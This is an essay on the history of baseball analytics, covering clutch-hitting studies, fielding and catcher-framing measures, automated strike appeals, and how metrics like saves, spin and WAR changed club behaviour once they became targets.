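In 2009 Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman, psychologists who had spent their careers on opposite sides of the argument about expert intuition, published a joint paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*. Klein had studied fire commanders who correctly sensed that a building was about to collapse. Kahneman had studied errors of judgement, starting with his own failures to predict which Israeli soldiers would make good officers. They agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust only if the environment is regular enough for visible signs to predict later events reliably, and the expert has had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. They also agreed that an expert's confidence is not a reliable sign that the intuition is right.

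They also observed that a professional can have skill in one part of a job and none in another, which describes scouts well. A scout who guesses a runner's time can check his stopwatch a second later, and one who guesses a pitch's speed can check the radar gun. After a few thousand tries he ought to be good at both. Judging whether a swing is too slow for a good fastball is harder, but if the player turns professional that summer, the scout may find out within months whether he was right.

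Forecasting what an 18-year-old will be at 25 meets neither condition well. The signs predict the result only loosely, because bodies change, arms break and some players learn more than others. Scouts wait years for the outcome, and it is hard to interpret. Schmidt failed because he never developed a second good pitch. His scouts may have misjudged him, or the Angels, who had drafted him, may have taught him badly, as Schmidt himself wonders. Successes are also rare. If a scout's recommendations lead to three draft picks a year and one in ten reaches the majors, he will have about three major leaguers to learn from after ten years.

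Clubs had the same trouble judging their scouts. Kiley McDaniel, who worked for four of them, told The Ringer that a club needed at least four or five years before it could grade a scout's reports on the lower minor leagues. By then the scout would have had several new contracts and a promotion, or been fired, and his skill would probably have changed. Mejdal said data had not helped much in identifying which scouts were best at judging which skills, and he guessed that most clubs went by experience. FanGraphs' *Dollar Sign on the Scout* tried to estimate what individual scouts were worth to their clubs, and its author knew of no earlier attempt.

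A formula forecasting the same teenagers' careers uses the same weak signs, but it can learn from thousands of past careers. A scout has to learn from his own cases and remember them honestly, which few people do. Sargent reviewed his reports every year to find his mistakes. More than twenty years later, he still regretted rating Mike Peeples, who never reached the majors, above the future All-Star Nomar Garciaparra in 1994.

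## 2004 to 2026: skills that experts described before the numbers could show them

Baseball people also believed in skills that no statistic measured. They thought that some batters hit better under pressure and that a good catcher could win his pitcher extra strikes. Statisticians looked for these skills in the records they had, and when they found no evidence of a skill they tended to conclude that it did not exist. They were roughly right about hitting under pressure, but badly wrong about catchers' ability to win strikes.

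### Cramer's test of clutch hitting

A clutch hitter is a batter who hits better when the game is at stake than at other times. To find such players, Cramer (1977, *Do Clutch Hitters Exist?*) needed one measure of hitting that took account of timing and another that ignored it.

Cramer's first measure used the work of two brothers, E. G. and H. D. Mills, who had estimated a team's chance of winning from almost 8,000 game situations and scored each batter by how far he raised or lowered it. Bobby Thomson's home run that won the 1951 pennant lifted the Giants' chance from 25 to 100 per cent and earned 1,470 points. A home run in the ninth inning of a game with a six-run gap earned about 5. Cramer's second measure gave a batter's hits and walks the same value regardless of when they came. It accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences between players on the first measure, and Cramer treated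 the remainder as each player's clutch performance for the year.

Cramer then checked whether players with a surplus in 1969 also tended to have one in 1970. The squared correlation was .038 for 60 National League players and .055 for 62 in the American League, so players' 1969 results accounted for about a twentieth of the differences among them in 1970. Carl Yastrzemski, whose late hitting had carried Boston to the 1967 pennant, was the most consistently untimely batter in the majors. Cramer concluded that clutch hitting "cannot be an important or a general phenomenon".

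Bill James and others then ran the same kind of test on many other beliefs. They concluded that winning close games was luck, that catchers had little effect on how many runs their pitchers allowed, and that no batter had a special weakness against left-handed pitchers beyond the one that all left-handed batters share.

### The fog

James retracted much of this in 2004. He had argued in 1988 that the last of these weaknesses was pure luck, because the batters with the widest gap between their averages against left- and right-handers one year had no wider a gap than other batters the next. In *Underestimating the Fog* (James 2004), he said that this "was just wrong". Many batters do have such tendencies, as managers had always believed.

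He explained that the test subtracts one uncertain number from another. A batter's averages against left-handers and right-handers each contain a lot of luck, and the gap between them contains the luck of both. Comparing this year's gap with next year's combines the luck of four averages.

Suppose that clutch skill is real and that a typical good clutch hitter bats ten points (.010) better in important moments. He has 150 important at-bats a season and 450 others, and is a .270 hitter overall. Luck alone will typically move his average by about 36 points over 150 at-bats and by about 21 over 450. The two combine as the square root of 36² + 21², so luck typically moves the gap between them by about 42 points, against 10 for skill. The correlation between one season's gap and the next should then be

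10² ÷ (10² + 42²) = about .05

When a researcher compares two seasons for 120 players, chance typically shifts the correlation by .09 in either direction. He will usually find no sign of the skill, although every player in the example has a real amount of it, good or bad. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, he would need about 2,700 pairs of seasons, and Cramer had 122.

James compared the analysts to a sentry who shines a bright light into a fog, sees no army and reports that the coast is clear. He also wrote that "random data proves nothing", because a study that fails completely will also produce random data.

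Phil Birnbaum, who edited a newsletter for baseball statisticians, thought this was false. In *Clutch Hitting and the Cramer Test* (Birnbaum 2008), he pointed out that you can measure what a test can detect. He repeated Cramer's test on 14 pairs of seasons between 1974 and 1990, with a simpler measure of clutch hitting, and never found a significant tendency for good clutch hitters to do well again. He then gave simulated players a clutch skill of known size and ran the test on them.

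| Typical size of clutch skill (points of batting average) | Simulated seasons in which the test detected it |
|---|---|
| 30 | 11 of 14 |
| 20 | 12 of 28 |
| 15 | 11 of 56 |
| 10 | 5 of 56 |
| Real players | 0 of 14 |

A skill of 20 or 30 points would have shown up in several of the real seasons. Birnbaum also pooled all 2,057 pairs, which made the test strong enough to detect a skill of 15 points almost every time, and still found nothing. If clutch skill exists, its typical size is less than 15 points and probably less than 10.

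James answered in *Mapping the Fog* (James 2008) with an imaginary league of 100 batters, 20 of whom had a clutch effect averaging 25 points. He calculated that the test had a 35 per cent chance of showing no consistency at all. But he had counted only whether each player was better or worse than usual in both years, not by how much. Birnbaum's *Response to "Mapping the Fog"* (2008) applied the full test to James's league and got a significant result in 11 of 56 simulated seasons, where chance would produce one or two. Birnbaum had the stronger argument. A study that finds no effect is evidence against effects large enough for it to have detected, but little evidence against smaller ones. Cramer's two seasons of data ruled out only a large skill, so he claimed too much in 1977, even though later data mostly supported his conclusion.

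By 2008 Retrosheet's volunteers had assembled half a century of play-by-play records. *Clutch Hitting Revisited* (Cramer and Palmer, 2008) used them to follow some 900 regular players from one season to the next. The squared correlation between consecutive seasons was .002 for clutch performance and .43 for on-base plus slugging percentage. In 2018 Palmer and Rob Mains examined 8,963 seasons by regular hitters since the war for Baseball Prospectus. They found 120 players who ranked in the best 5 per cent for clutch hitting in one year and the worst 5 per cent in another. David Ortiz of Boston, whom many fans consider the greatest clutch hitter of his time, was 2.7 standard deviations above expectation in 2005, 2.3 below it in 2007 and 2.7 below it in 2011.

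The studies that did find a clutch-hitting skill found a tiny one. Dan Agonistes' *Clutch Hitting Fact or Fiction* (2004) describes an analysis in which an average hitter gets on base 49 times in about 150 important turns at bat. A good clutch hitter gets on base 1.1 more times, while luck typically changes the total by 5.7. In Tangotiger's *Clutch Hitting Exists* (2003), Tom Tango had pointed out that even if everybody agrees the skill is real, you cannot tell from a player's statistics whether he has it.

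Clubs that win through good timing cannot expect it to last either. In late August 2018 Seattle had won 74 games and lost 57, ten more wins than its hits, walks and outs implied. The Los Angeles Dodgers had won 70 and lost 61, eight fewer wins than theirs implied. FanGraphs' *The Most Important Thing About Clutch* compared every team since 1974 with the same team a year later and found almost no tendency for good timing to carry over. The Dodgers won 22 of their remaining 32 games and reached the World Series. Seattle won 15 of 31 and missed the playoffs.

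In *Clutch Hitting in the Major Leagues* (2013), the psychologist Leonard Newman argued that anxious or self-conscious players drop out long before the majors, so those who remain differ too little in how they handle pressure for any test to separate them. This resembles McCracken's suggestion that scouts had already weeded out the pitchers who gave up too many hits. Newman predicted that Cramer's test would find clutch hitters in college baseball. If so, coaches who say they have seen players crack under pressure are right about the players they grew up with, but they shouldn't expect the same among professionals.

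The other attempt looked for a better measure. Baseball Prospectus' *I Believe in Clutch Hitting* recorded how much more often each batter swung at the first pitch in important situations. This tendency had a year-to-year correlation of .30, compared with .074 for the usual clutch statistic, so pressure does seem to change how some men bat. When a reader asked whether it made them better hitters, the writer said he hadn't had time to check.

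### Why error counts failed

Fielding did have an official statistic, fielding percentage, which is the share of a player's chances that he handles without an error. Like the error count, it leaves out the balls he never reaches.

Suppose two shortstops each have 400 ground balls hit toward them. The first reaches 320 and botches 20, so he makes 300 plays and has a fielding percentage of .938. The second reaches 280 and botches 8, so he makes 272 plays and has a fielding percentage of .971. The first has made 28 more outs, even though the second looks much safer by fielding percentage. By Palmer's values for singles and outs, those 28 outs are worth about 22 runs, or roughly two wins.

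In the 1970s James suggested counting the plays a fielder made per game. This was an improvement, but a shortstop whose pitchers give up many ground balls will make more plays than an equally good one whose pitchers do not. From the late 1980s companies paid people to watch each game and record the direction, distance and type of every batted ball. Analysts could then correct for this problem by working out how often an average shortstop turned each kind of ball into an out. If the average shortstop makes a play 30 per cent of the time, one who makes it gets credit for 0.7 of an out, and one who misses it loses 0.3. Mitchel Lichtman's Ultimate Zone Rating (UZR) and John Dewan's Defensive Runs Saved add up these credits over a season and convert them into runs.

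The new fielding measures often matched what good observers thought. Everyone who watched Ozzie Smith thought he was a wonderful shortstop, and the measures confirmed it. But between 2004 and 2010 the league's managers and coaches voted Derek Jeter the best-fielding shortstop in the American League five times, though by the new measures he was one of the worst regular fielders in baseball. Jeter rarely dropped the ball and made a spectacular leaping throw. When a ball rolled two feet past him, most people thought it was a clean hit, because they couldn't see that another shortstop would have fielded it.

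Clubs soon acted on this. According to Lewis, Oakland had already estimated before the 2002 season that it would lose about 15 runs by replacing Johnny Damon in centre field. Tampa Bay allowed 944 runs in 2007, the most in the majors. It then traded for the shortstop Jason Bartlett and moved its third baseman to second base to make room for Evan Longoria, a better fielder. In 2008 it allowed 671 runs, went from 66 wins to 97 and reached the World Series. Better pitching helped too, but Tampa Bay also went from last to first in the share of batted balls it turned into outs. Seattle collected good fielders for 2009 and improved from 61 wins to 85. It kept to the same approach in 2010 with a team that could hardly hit, scored 513 runs and fell back to 61 wins.

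These numbers were also subject to the random noise that James called fog. Only a few dozen balls a season are difficult enough to separate good fielders from ordinary ones, so analysts usually wanted about three years of data before trusting a rating. *Measuring Catcher Defense* (The Yankee Analysts, 2011) noted that UZR still had plenty of detractors. The underlying data also depended on human judgement. Observers could disagree about whether a ball was a fly ball or a line drive, and the companies' counts of ground balls did not match.

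The analysts Derek Carty and Patrick DiCaprio argued about scouts in Baseball Prospectus. DiCaprio said it made sense to measure the speed of a player's swing but not to have a scout judge it. Carty replied that DiCaprio already used ground-ball counts, which also came from people watching, and that a rough reading was better than none until somebody built an instrument. A scout might notice that a hitter had changed his swing, while a forecast from past statistics would go on treating him as the same hitter. DiCaprio expected technology to make scouts obsolete, and he was right that instruments would come. The league has published the speed of every major-league swing since 2024. But Carty was right that rough judgements were worth using in the meantime, as the case of the catchers shows.

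### The catcher's extra strikes

When a batter doesn't swing, the umpire behind the catcher decides whether the pitch was a strike, meaning it crossed the target area called the strike zone, or a ball, meaning it missed. Pitches near the edge could go either way, and coaches had long taught that the catcher could influence the call. If he lunges at a low pitch and his glove keeps moving down, it looks like a ball. If he gets his glove there early and keeps his head and body still, the same pitch looks like a strike. Baseball people call this framing, and they praised the catchers who did it well.

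Statisticians had looked for the catcher's influence in the runs his pitchers allowed. In 1999 Keith Woolner compared how pitchers did with different catchers and found no lasting differences he could credit to the catcher. This became the standard view, according to The Hardball Times' *Do Catchers Have an ERA?* (2011). James had held this view for 25 years, but in 2004 he wrote that there was not "a scintilla of evidence" for it, because many of the pitcher-catcher pairs in such studies had worked together for only 40 or 50 innings.

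Some arithmetic supports him. Over 50 innings, luck typically changes the number of runs a team allows by about seven in either direction. A catcher who saves 20 runs in a 120-game season would be one of the most valuable fielders in baseball, but he saves only about one run in 50 innings. No study of runs allowed over so few innings could have detected his skill.

Analysts got a better measure of catchers by studying individual pitches instead of runs. In 2006 a company named Sportvision began installing a camera system called PITCHf/x in major-league ballparks. It tracked each pitch and calculated where it crossed the plate, to within about an inch. By 2008 the system covered every park, and anyone could download the data. Analysts could now take two pitches that crossed the same spot with different catchers behind the plate and see whether the umpire had called both of them strikes. A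 regular catcher receives thousands of such pitches a year, and the comparison removes most of the luck that decides whether runs score.

Dan Turkenkopf, Matthew Carruth and Bill Letson each found large differences between catchers. According to Mike Fast's *Removing the Mask* (2011), the effects were so large "as to be almost unbelievable", partly because the estimates gave catchers credit for their pitchers' skill. Tom Glavine, for example, hit his catcher's target so reliably that umpires gave him strikes several inches off the plate, which made any catcher he threw to look very good. Fast therefore calculated how many extra strikes each pitcher usually got and credited the catcher only with those beyond that number. He valued each extra strike at 0.13 runs, Turkenkopf's estimate of the average difference between a ball and a strike on a close pitch.

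By this measure, José Molina had saved his teams 73 runs from 2007 to 2011, according to Baseball Prospectus. He had gained them about 560 extra strikes on the 18,788 pitches the umpire had to call, or roughly two a game. Ryan Doumit had lost Pittsburgh 66 runs, most of them in 2008, The Sports Daily reported. Fast thought Doumit's main trouble was moving his head as he caught the ball, which a coach would have told him too. Clutch hitting had failed the test of consistency from year to year, but Grantland noted that Fast found framing more consistent than on-base or slugging percentage.

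The coaches had been right that the skill existed, but they didn't know how much it was worth. Molina had been a substitute for most of his career, and Pittsburgh kept using Doumit as a catcher. A club that knew Molina was saving dozens of runs and Doumit was giving them away would not have kept Molina on the bench or Doumit behind the plate. Experts could name and teach the skill, but clubs needed camera data to measure it on the same scale as hitting, so that a general manager could weigh a catcher's glove against his weak bat.

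### Clubs buy it and teach it

Houston hired Fast. Tampa Bay signed Molina for 2012 at $1.5 million, when he was 36 and could barely hit. Baseball Prospectus' *The 50 Run Receiver* estimated that his framing saved about 50 runs that year in only 80 starts, enough to make him the most valuable player on the team and one of the 15 best in baseball. The estimate implies more than four extra strikes a game and may be too generous, but even 25 runs would have been a bargain at $1.5 million. Baseball Prospectus later replaced its method with the one described in *Moving Beyond WOWY*, which estimates the effects of catcher, pitcher and umpire together and can also rate catchers who played before the cameras were installed.

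Pay for good framers rose quickly. Pittsburgh gave Russell Martin, another excellent framer, $17 million for two years, and after 2014 Toronto gave him $82 million for five, though by then he had also become a good hitter. Yadier Molina of St Louis, José's younger brother, had always been known for his fielding, and Baseball Prospectus credited him with about 35 runs from framing in 2012 alone. *A hierarchical Bayesian model of pitch framing* (2020) recounts a 2015 game in which television announcers attributed an umpire's uneven strike zone to the skill of Houston's catcher.

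Clubs also taught framing. Catchers learned to set up with one knee on the ground, which helps them get under low pitches, and coaches could now check every drill against the umpires' calls. José Molina became the Angels' catching coach. The worst framers lost their jobs or moved to other positions and the rest improved, so it became harder to be better than average. The league's website, Baseball Savant, now publishes framing figures for every regular catcher, calculated at 0.125 runs per strike. Patrick Bailey of San Francisco led the league in 2023 and 2024, when umpires called strikes on 52.7 per cent of the pitches he caught around the edge of the zone.

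Catchers also help choose which pitch to throw, and players think this matters a great deal. Analysts have found no camera that can isolate this skill, so it is still roughly where framing was in 2004, described by experts but not yet visible in the statistics.

### Appeals to the machine

Framing has value only because human umpires make mistakes. Since 2026 the major leagues have used the automated ball-strike system, which relies on cameras, to correct some of them. The umpire still calls every pitch, but the batter, pitcher or catcher may appeal immediately, without help from the bench, and the system's ruling is final. Each team starts a game with two appeals and loses one only when an appeal fails.

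*Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (Blum, 2026) reports that in the first season the machine overturned 54 per cent of the calls that players challenged, and that catchers did far better than batters. The overall rate was close to the 52 per cent in a 2025 spring training trial, when catchers won 56 per cent of their challenges, batters 50 and pitchers 41. A catcher has the best view of where the ball crosses the plate, while a batter called out on strikes has a strong reason to hope the umpire was wrong.

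Cincinnati gained the most runs from appeals, a net 16.8 over the season, and Cleveland lost the most, 13.4. That gap is worth about three wins, so deciding when to appeal is a skill that clubs will want to teach. But Cleveland still reached the playoffs, as did eight other clubs that ranked 15th or lower in runs gained from appeals, including the Dodgers and Milwaukee. FanGraphs' *The Untapped Keg of Overturnable Pitches* (2026) argued that Milwaukee could have scored even more.

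Baseball Reference's *Pitch framing* records the expectation that robot umpires would make framing less important. Under the appeal system the loss is probably modest. In the 2025 trial, batters overturned about one strike call a game, or one every two games for each team's catcher. If an excellent framer gains two strikes a game on an average catcher before appeals, but has twice as many overturned as the average catcher because more of his strikes are doubtful, his advantage falls to about 1.5 strikes a game. Batters may save their appeals for the most important pitches, which would reduce it somewhat more. But a catcher who knows the zone well can now also win strikes by appealing pitches called balls.

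The league had the more drastic option of letting the machine call every pitch. Its top minor leagues did this in half their games in 2023, and framing had no value in those games.

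## 2015 to 2025: what happened when the measures became targets

Clubs counted the extra strikes their catchers won, paid for them and coached catchers to win more, and catchers improved. Few measures remain so useful once money depends on them. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, described a failure of British monetary policy. Officials had found a steady relationship between the amount of money people held, their incomes and interest rates. When they relied on it to control the money supply, banks and borrowers changed their behaviour and the relationship no longer held. People now call the general point Goodhart's law and usually quote a later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

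In 1976 the psychologist Donald Campbell made much the same point about schools. Test scores are a fair guide to what pupils know as long as teachers aim at general competence. If teachers aim at the scores instead, pupils can raise them by practising the test, and a high score no longer means that a child reads well. A catcher has no such shortcut, because his team wants the umpire's call itself. Other baseball statistics were less closely tied to what they stood for.

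### Managing to the save rule

The oldest case did not come from sabermetrics. In 1959 Elroy Face, a relief pitcher for Pittsburgh (one who comes in after the starting pitcher), won 18 games and lost one. The Chicago sportswriter Jerome Holtzman noticed that Face had got some of those wins by letting the other team tie the score before Pittsburgh's hitters regained the lead. Holtzman proposed the save, a statistic for relievers who protected a lead. It became official in 1969, and the present rule dates from 1975. A reliever earns a save by finishing a game his team wins, if he is not the winning pitcher and meets one of three conditions. He can come in with a lead of three runs or fewer and pitch a full inning; come in when the tying run is on base, at bat or next to bat; or pitch the last three innings.

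Managers at first used their best reliever whenever a game was in danger. Goose Gossage led the American League with 26 saves in 1975 and pitched 141 innings, often coming in well before the ninth with runners on base. In 1988 Tony La Russa, Oakland's manager, began keeping Dennis Eckersley for the ninth inning of games the team led. Eckersley had 48 saves in 1990 and pitched only 73 innings. Other managers copied La Russa, and soon nearly every club had a "closer" whose job closely matched the conditions for a save.

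The save rule makes little sense when the lead is three runs. An average team scores three or more runs in only about one inning in twenty, so an ordinary pitcher will nearly always hold a three-run lead in the ninth. With a one-run lead, he will allow at least the tying run about a quarter of the time. A closer gets the same save for protecting either lead. With a three-run lead, he can even give up two runs in his one inning, a rate of 18 runs a game, and still get the save. David Smith, the founder of Retrosheet, studied more than seventy seasons and found that teams leading after eight innings won about 95 per cent of the time, both before and after clubs had closers.

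In October 2016 Baltimore played Toronto in a playoff game that would end the loser's season. Baltimore's closer, Zack Britton, had converted all 47 of his save chances that year and had an earned run average of 0.54. With the game tied, the manager, Buck Showalter, held Britton back for a lead to save. He used six other relievers, and in the eleventh inning the last of them gave up a three-run home run that won the game for Toronto.

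La Russa had better reasons than the save statistic for giving Eckersley short, predictable outings. Eckersley was in his mid-thirties, short outings kept him fresh, and a pitcher who knows when he will work can prepare for it. But saves also affected pay, because arbitration panels gave weight to traditional statistics. By 2017 the Yankees' Dellin Betances had been an All-Star three years running, but he had mostly pitched the seventh and eighth innings and had only 22 career saves. He asked for $5 million, the Yankees offered $3 million, and the panel chose the Yankees' figure. Afterwards the club's president told reporters that Betances was no more a closer than he himself was an astronaut. A reliever who agreed to pitch whenever his team most needed him could lose a good deal of money.

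### From choosing pitchers to changing them

In 2015, Major League Baseball (MLB) installed Statcast in every major-league park to track the ball and all the players with radar and cameras. In 2020, the league switched to cameras alone for tracking the ball. Statcast records each pitch's speed, spin, vertical and horizontal movement, and release point. For each batted ball, it records the speed and angle at which the ball left the bat.

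Analysts used these records to rate a pitch by its physical qualities, regardless of what the batter did with it. They first give every past pitch a value in runs, using an expected-runs table like Lindsey's that also accounts for balls and strikes. They then train a model to estimate how many runs pitches of a given speed, movement and release point add or prevent on average, and the model's estimate becomes the rating for any new pitch of that kind. A fast, sharply breaking slider gets a high rating even if the batter hit it over the fence. Baseball people call this quality "stuff", and the best-known public version of the rating, Stuff+, sets the average pitch at 100.

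Ratings based on a pitch's speed and movement need less data than older statistics. A pitcher's earned run average takes a season or more to separate his skill from luck and fielding, but his pitches have much the same speed and movement every time he throws them, so a game or two is enough to rate them. This also made the ratings useful in practice sessions, where a pitcher can't wait for his earned run average to show whether a new grip works. A Rapsodo, a portable tracking device, shows him the spin and movement of each pitch within seconds, and an Edgertronic high-speed camera shows how the ball left his fingers, so he can try twenty grips in an afternoon and keep the best.

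INFORMS's *From Moneyball to Betterball* (2021) describes how clubs turned from buying undervalued players to improving the players they had. A club that improves a pitcher in his first three seasons gets millions of dollars' worth of extra performance for close to the minimum salary, and it can try this on every pitcher in its minor-league system. In January 2018 Houston traded for Gerrit Cole, a talented pitcher coming off an ordinary year for Pittsburgh, and had him throw fewer sinking fastballs and more high fastballs and breaking balls. His earned run average fell from 4.26 to 2.88, and his strikeouts rose from 196 to 276 in about the same number of innings.

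Some pitchers raised their spin rates without any training, by putting sticky substances on their fingers. This was against the rules, but umpires had mostly ignored it. In June 2021 the league ordered umpires to check pitchers' hands and gloves, and spin rates dropped within weeks. The machines had measured the spin correctly, and the ball had moved more, but clubs that took high spin as a sign of a pitcher's ability had been misled.

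### Speed and elbows

Pitchers also learned to throw harder. The average fastball went from about 91 miles an hour in 2008 to about 94 in 2024. The Baltimore Banner reported that clubs put pitchers on the injured list 212 times in 2005 and 485 times in 2024, and that the days lost rose from 13,666 to 32,257. The average stay rose from 64 days to 67, which suggests that the extra cases were not mostly minor ones, though clubs may have become quicker to list a pitcher with a sore arm.

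The most feared injury is a torn ligament on the inside of the elbow. Tommy John surgery, named after the first pitcher to have it, in 1974, replaces the ligament with a tendon from elsewhere, and the patient usually misses a year or more. According to Sports Illustrated, 281 major- and minor-league pitchers had the surgery in a single year, 69 per cent more than in 2015.

The league began a study of pitcher injuries in autumn 2023 and published it in December 2024. Its staff interviewed more than 200 people, including former pitchers, surgeons, biomechanics specialists, coaches, trainers, executives and agents. Most blamed the injuries on throwing harder, designing pitches for more spin and movement, and using full effort on every pitch, in practice as well as in games. *MLB releases report on injuries to pitchers* (2024) quotes an orthopaedic surgeon who said that if he had to choose one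 factor, it would be fastball speed.

Interviews show what people in baseball believe. Glenn Fleisig, who directs research at the American Sports Medicine Institute and advises the league on injuries, said the survey "does not prove what the issues are". He had worried that 200 people would give 200 different answers, and their agreement showed him where to look next. But they had all watched the same two trends rise together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 200 independent observations would be. Many other things also rose between 2008 and 2024, so the correlation alone doesn't establish a cause. Ten years earlier, Fleisig's research had pointed to overuse in a generation that grew up playing baseball all year round.

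Speed alone doesn't explain the timing of injuries either. Injuries during the season declined somewhat after 2021, though pitchers were still throwing faster, and the peak moved to spring training. Those interviewed suggested that pitchers now spend the winter adding speed and new pitches at private training centres, and arrive with tired arms. That could be right, but the decline may also reflect unusually high injuries in 2021, which followed a season that the pandemic had cut to 60 games.

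The league also had a stake in the answer. In 2023 it introduced a pitch clock, which limits the time between pitches, and in April 2024 the players' union blamed the clock for a run of elbow injuries. The league's study found no evidence linking the two, according to TSN's *MLB study*. That may well be true, since the rise in injuries began long before the clock, but the league was not the ideal investigator of its own rule.

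Better evidence comes from comparing one pitcher with another. In 2016 Chalmers and colleagues compared the speeds of pitchers who had later needed the operation with those of pitchers who had not. The first group's fastest pitches were about one mile an hour faster on average, and speed was the study's best predictor. Yet all the predictors together accounted for only 7 per cent of the variation in who had surgery. Laboratories can also measure the increase in twisting force on a pitcher's elbow when he throws harder. Speed very probably raises the risk, but nobody can yet predict how another two miles an hour would affect a particular pitcher.

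A pitcher who can gain two miles an hour by risking injury will usually do it. theScore's *MLB pitching-injury study knows the causes, but solutions may be elusive* reports that throwing harder is difficult to stop because it works. A minor leaguer who throws 92 miles an hour may never get a major-league job, while one who throws 96 may get a job and then tear a ligament. His club has other young pitchers to replace him. One club's pitching executive told the league that a pitcher who eased off and gave up a home run would blame himself.

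The same pressure affects high school players. At the Perfect Game National Showcase, where teenagers perform for scouts, the number throwing 95 miles an hour or more has risen sharply in a decade. A college coach told the league that earned run average came last on a recruit's profile, after speed, spin and movement. Clubs now draft more pitchers who have already had elbow reconstruction surgery.

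### Three infielders on one side

Unlike the demands clubs made on pitchers, which injured their arms, the defensive shift hurt nobody. Clubs were putting fielders where the ball went. Normally, two of the four infielders stand on each side of second base. Most left-handed hitters who swing for power hit their ground balls to the right side, so a club could move a third infielder there and leave one to cover the left.

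Whether the shift reduces hits depends on the hitter. Suppose that two infielders on one side turn 76 per cent of the ground balls hit there into outs, three turn 86 per cent, and one turns 50 per cent. A left-hander who hits 85 of every 100 ground balls to the right gets 24 hits against the normal arrangement and about 19 against the shift, which puts three infielders on the right. One who hits only 60 to the right gets 24 hits against the normal arrangement and about 28 against the shift, so the shift helps him. With these figures, the shift reduces hits only if a hitter sends more than about 72 per cent of his ground balls to one side. Managers could only guess who those hitters were before companies recorded the direction of every batted ball.

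Cleveland tried the infield shift on Ted Williams in 1946, but few clubs used it until Tampa Bay and some others took it up around 2010. Clubs shifted on fewer than 2,500 balls in play in 2011 and on more than 13,000 in 2014. According to Statcast, they shifted for about 14 per cent of all turns at bat in 2016 and 34 per cent in 2022, when the figure for left-handed hitters was more than half. Some hitters tapped the ball to the empty side for a single, but a man who can hit 30 home runs gives up a lot by doing that, which suited the fielding side.

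The shift was less successful than its growing use suggests. Russell Carleton calculated in 2018 that pitchers threw more balls outside the strike zone with the shift on, and that the extra walks cancelled much of the benefit. Since 2023 the league has required teams to have two infielders on each side of second base, all standing on the infield, when the pitcher throws.

Batting improved in 2023, when the league banned infield shifts, but the league also introduced a pitch clock and larger bases that year. Lee Kennedy-Shaffer's *Effects of Major League Baseball's Ban on Infield Shifts* (2024) estimates the ban's effect by comparing the change in results for left-handed hitters with the change for right-handers, whom clubs had shifted against much less. The other new rules affected both groups, so their effects should cancel out. The ban added about nine points to left-handers' batting average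 on balls in play, or three or four hits a year for a regular with 400 balls in play. A few hitters seem to have gained far more, and others who had faced the shift constantly gained almost nothing.

INFORMS's *Reshaping Baseball* (2025) points to stars such as Corey Seager, whose on-base plus slugging percentage jumped by more than 200 points in 2023. Most of that gain must have come from something other than that year's limits on infield shifts. With several hundred hitters to choose from, it is easy to find a dramatic example afterwards. The article is more useful on how clubs responded. The limits do not apply to outfielders, so some clubs moved them instead.

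### What no club was counting

The league restricted the shift to make the game livelier, not to give each left-hander three or four more hits. Strikeouts and home runs had become more common, which left less for fielders and runners to do. Batters struck out in 16.4 per cent of their turns at the plate in 2005 and 23.0 per cent in 2019. In 2018, for the first time, major-league hitters had more strikeouts than hits. Home runs reached a record 6,776 in 2019, partly because the ball flew further than usual.

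Palmer's run values explain why clubs let strikeouts rise. A strikeout loses a team hardly more runs than any other out. Suppose a hitter learns to swing upward, loses 15 singles a year to strikeouts and turns ten other outs into home runs. Each lost single takes away the 0.47 runs of the single and another 0.3 for the new out, or about 11.5 runs in all. Each new home run adds 1.40 runs plus the 0.3 of the out it replaces, or 17 in all. His team gains more than five runs a year, so a sensible club will teach him the swing. McCracken had also shown that strikeouts were one of the few things a pitcher controls, so clubs looked for pitchers who got them.

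Each of these choices was right for the club that made it. But clubs depend on the appeal of the game as a whole to sell tickets, and no front office measured whether people enjoyed watching. A club that told its hitters to put the ball in play to entertain the crowd would lose games, and its fans might not appreciate that. When Theo Epstein left the Chicago Cubs in 2020, after winning the World Series with both Boston and the Cubs, he said that executives like him had unwittingly made baseball less entertaining by using analytics to improve their teams. The league then hired him as a consultant on changes to the game.

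The rules of 2023 came out of that work. The average game that season took 2 hours 40 minutes, 24 minutes less than the year before. Attendance rose from about 65 million to 71 million, though the 2022 season had begun late because of a labour dispute. The number of strikeouts hardly changed. According to Sports Illustrated, the league's study of injuries found that strikeouts, the decline of the starting pitcher and the constant turnover of players were not "fan friendly".

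### A formula for salaries

In November 2021 the league proposed replacing young players' salary arbitration hearings with a formula based on wins above replacement (WAR), an estimate of a player's whole contribution. In arbitration, as CBS Sports' *MLB proposes determining arbitration salaries by using the WAR statistic, per report* explains, the player and the club each name a figure and a panel has to choose one of the two, so the club spends the hearing criticizing its own player. theScore's *MLB proposes replacing arbitration with WAR-based pay* reports that the formula would have used a player's years in the majors and his career WAR as calculated by FanGraphs, with recent seasons counting for more. An agent gave the proposal "zero chance" with the union, and the union did not accept it.

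The objections went beyond bargaining. A former consultant to the New York Mets gave an example in Baseball Prospectus in which Smith hits a hard line drive straight at the shortstop, while Jones mishits a ball that drops in for a single. A WAR formula can reward what happened or what usually happens after such contact, and there is a reasonable case for each. An analyst can pick one and explain why while WAR is only a topic of argument, but once salaries depend on it, a small revision "might buy someone a house". The formula also has to change as baseball does, so the two sides must either freeze it and let it become as outdated as batting average, or pay somebody independent to revise it and accept revisions that cost them money.

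He also foresaw gaming. FanGraphs rates pitchers by a formula built on McCracken's idea, fielding-independent pitching, which in its standard form is

(13 × home runs + 3 × (walks + batters hit) − 2 × strikeouts) ÷ innings + a constant

Twenty more strikeouts over 180 innings lower a pitcher's figure by 0.22 runs per nine innings, or about 4.4 runs in total, which is worth nearly half a win. Getting twenty more weak ground balls does not change the figure. A pitcher paid by this formula would therefore have a strong incentive to seek strikeouts, and baseball already had too many. Clubs could also cheat by benching a young player just before he qualified for more money.

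Baseball Reference's version of WAR starts from the runs a pitcher allowed and adjusts for the fielders behind him. In June 2026 the Philadelphia pitcher Cristopher Sánchez was worth 5.2 wins by its count and 3.9 by FanGraphs', according to TSN's *State of WAR* (2026). The gap can be much larger over a career. Walter Johnson, who pitched from 1907 to 1927, is worth 168.4 wins on one site and 125.9 on the other. Tom Tango, whose work underlies both versions, is pleased that they disagree, because the truth then probably lies somewhere between them. That is a good attitude for a researcher, but a player whose salary depended on the choice of version would want to know which one the league meant to use.

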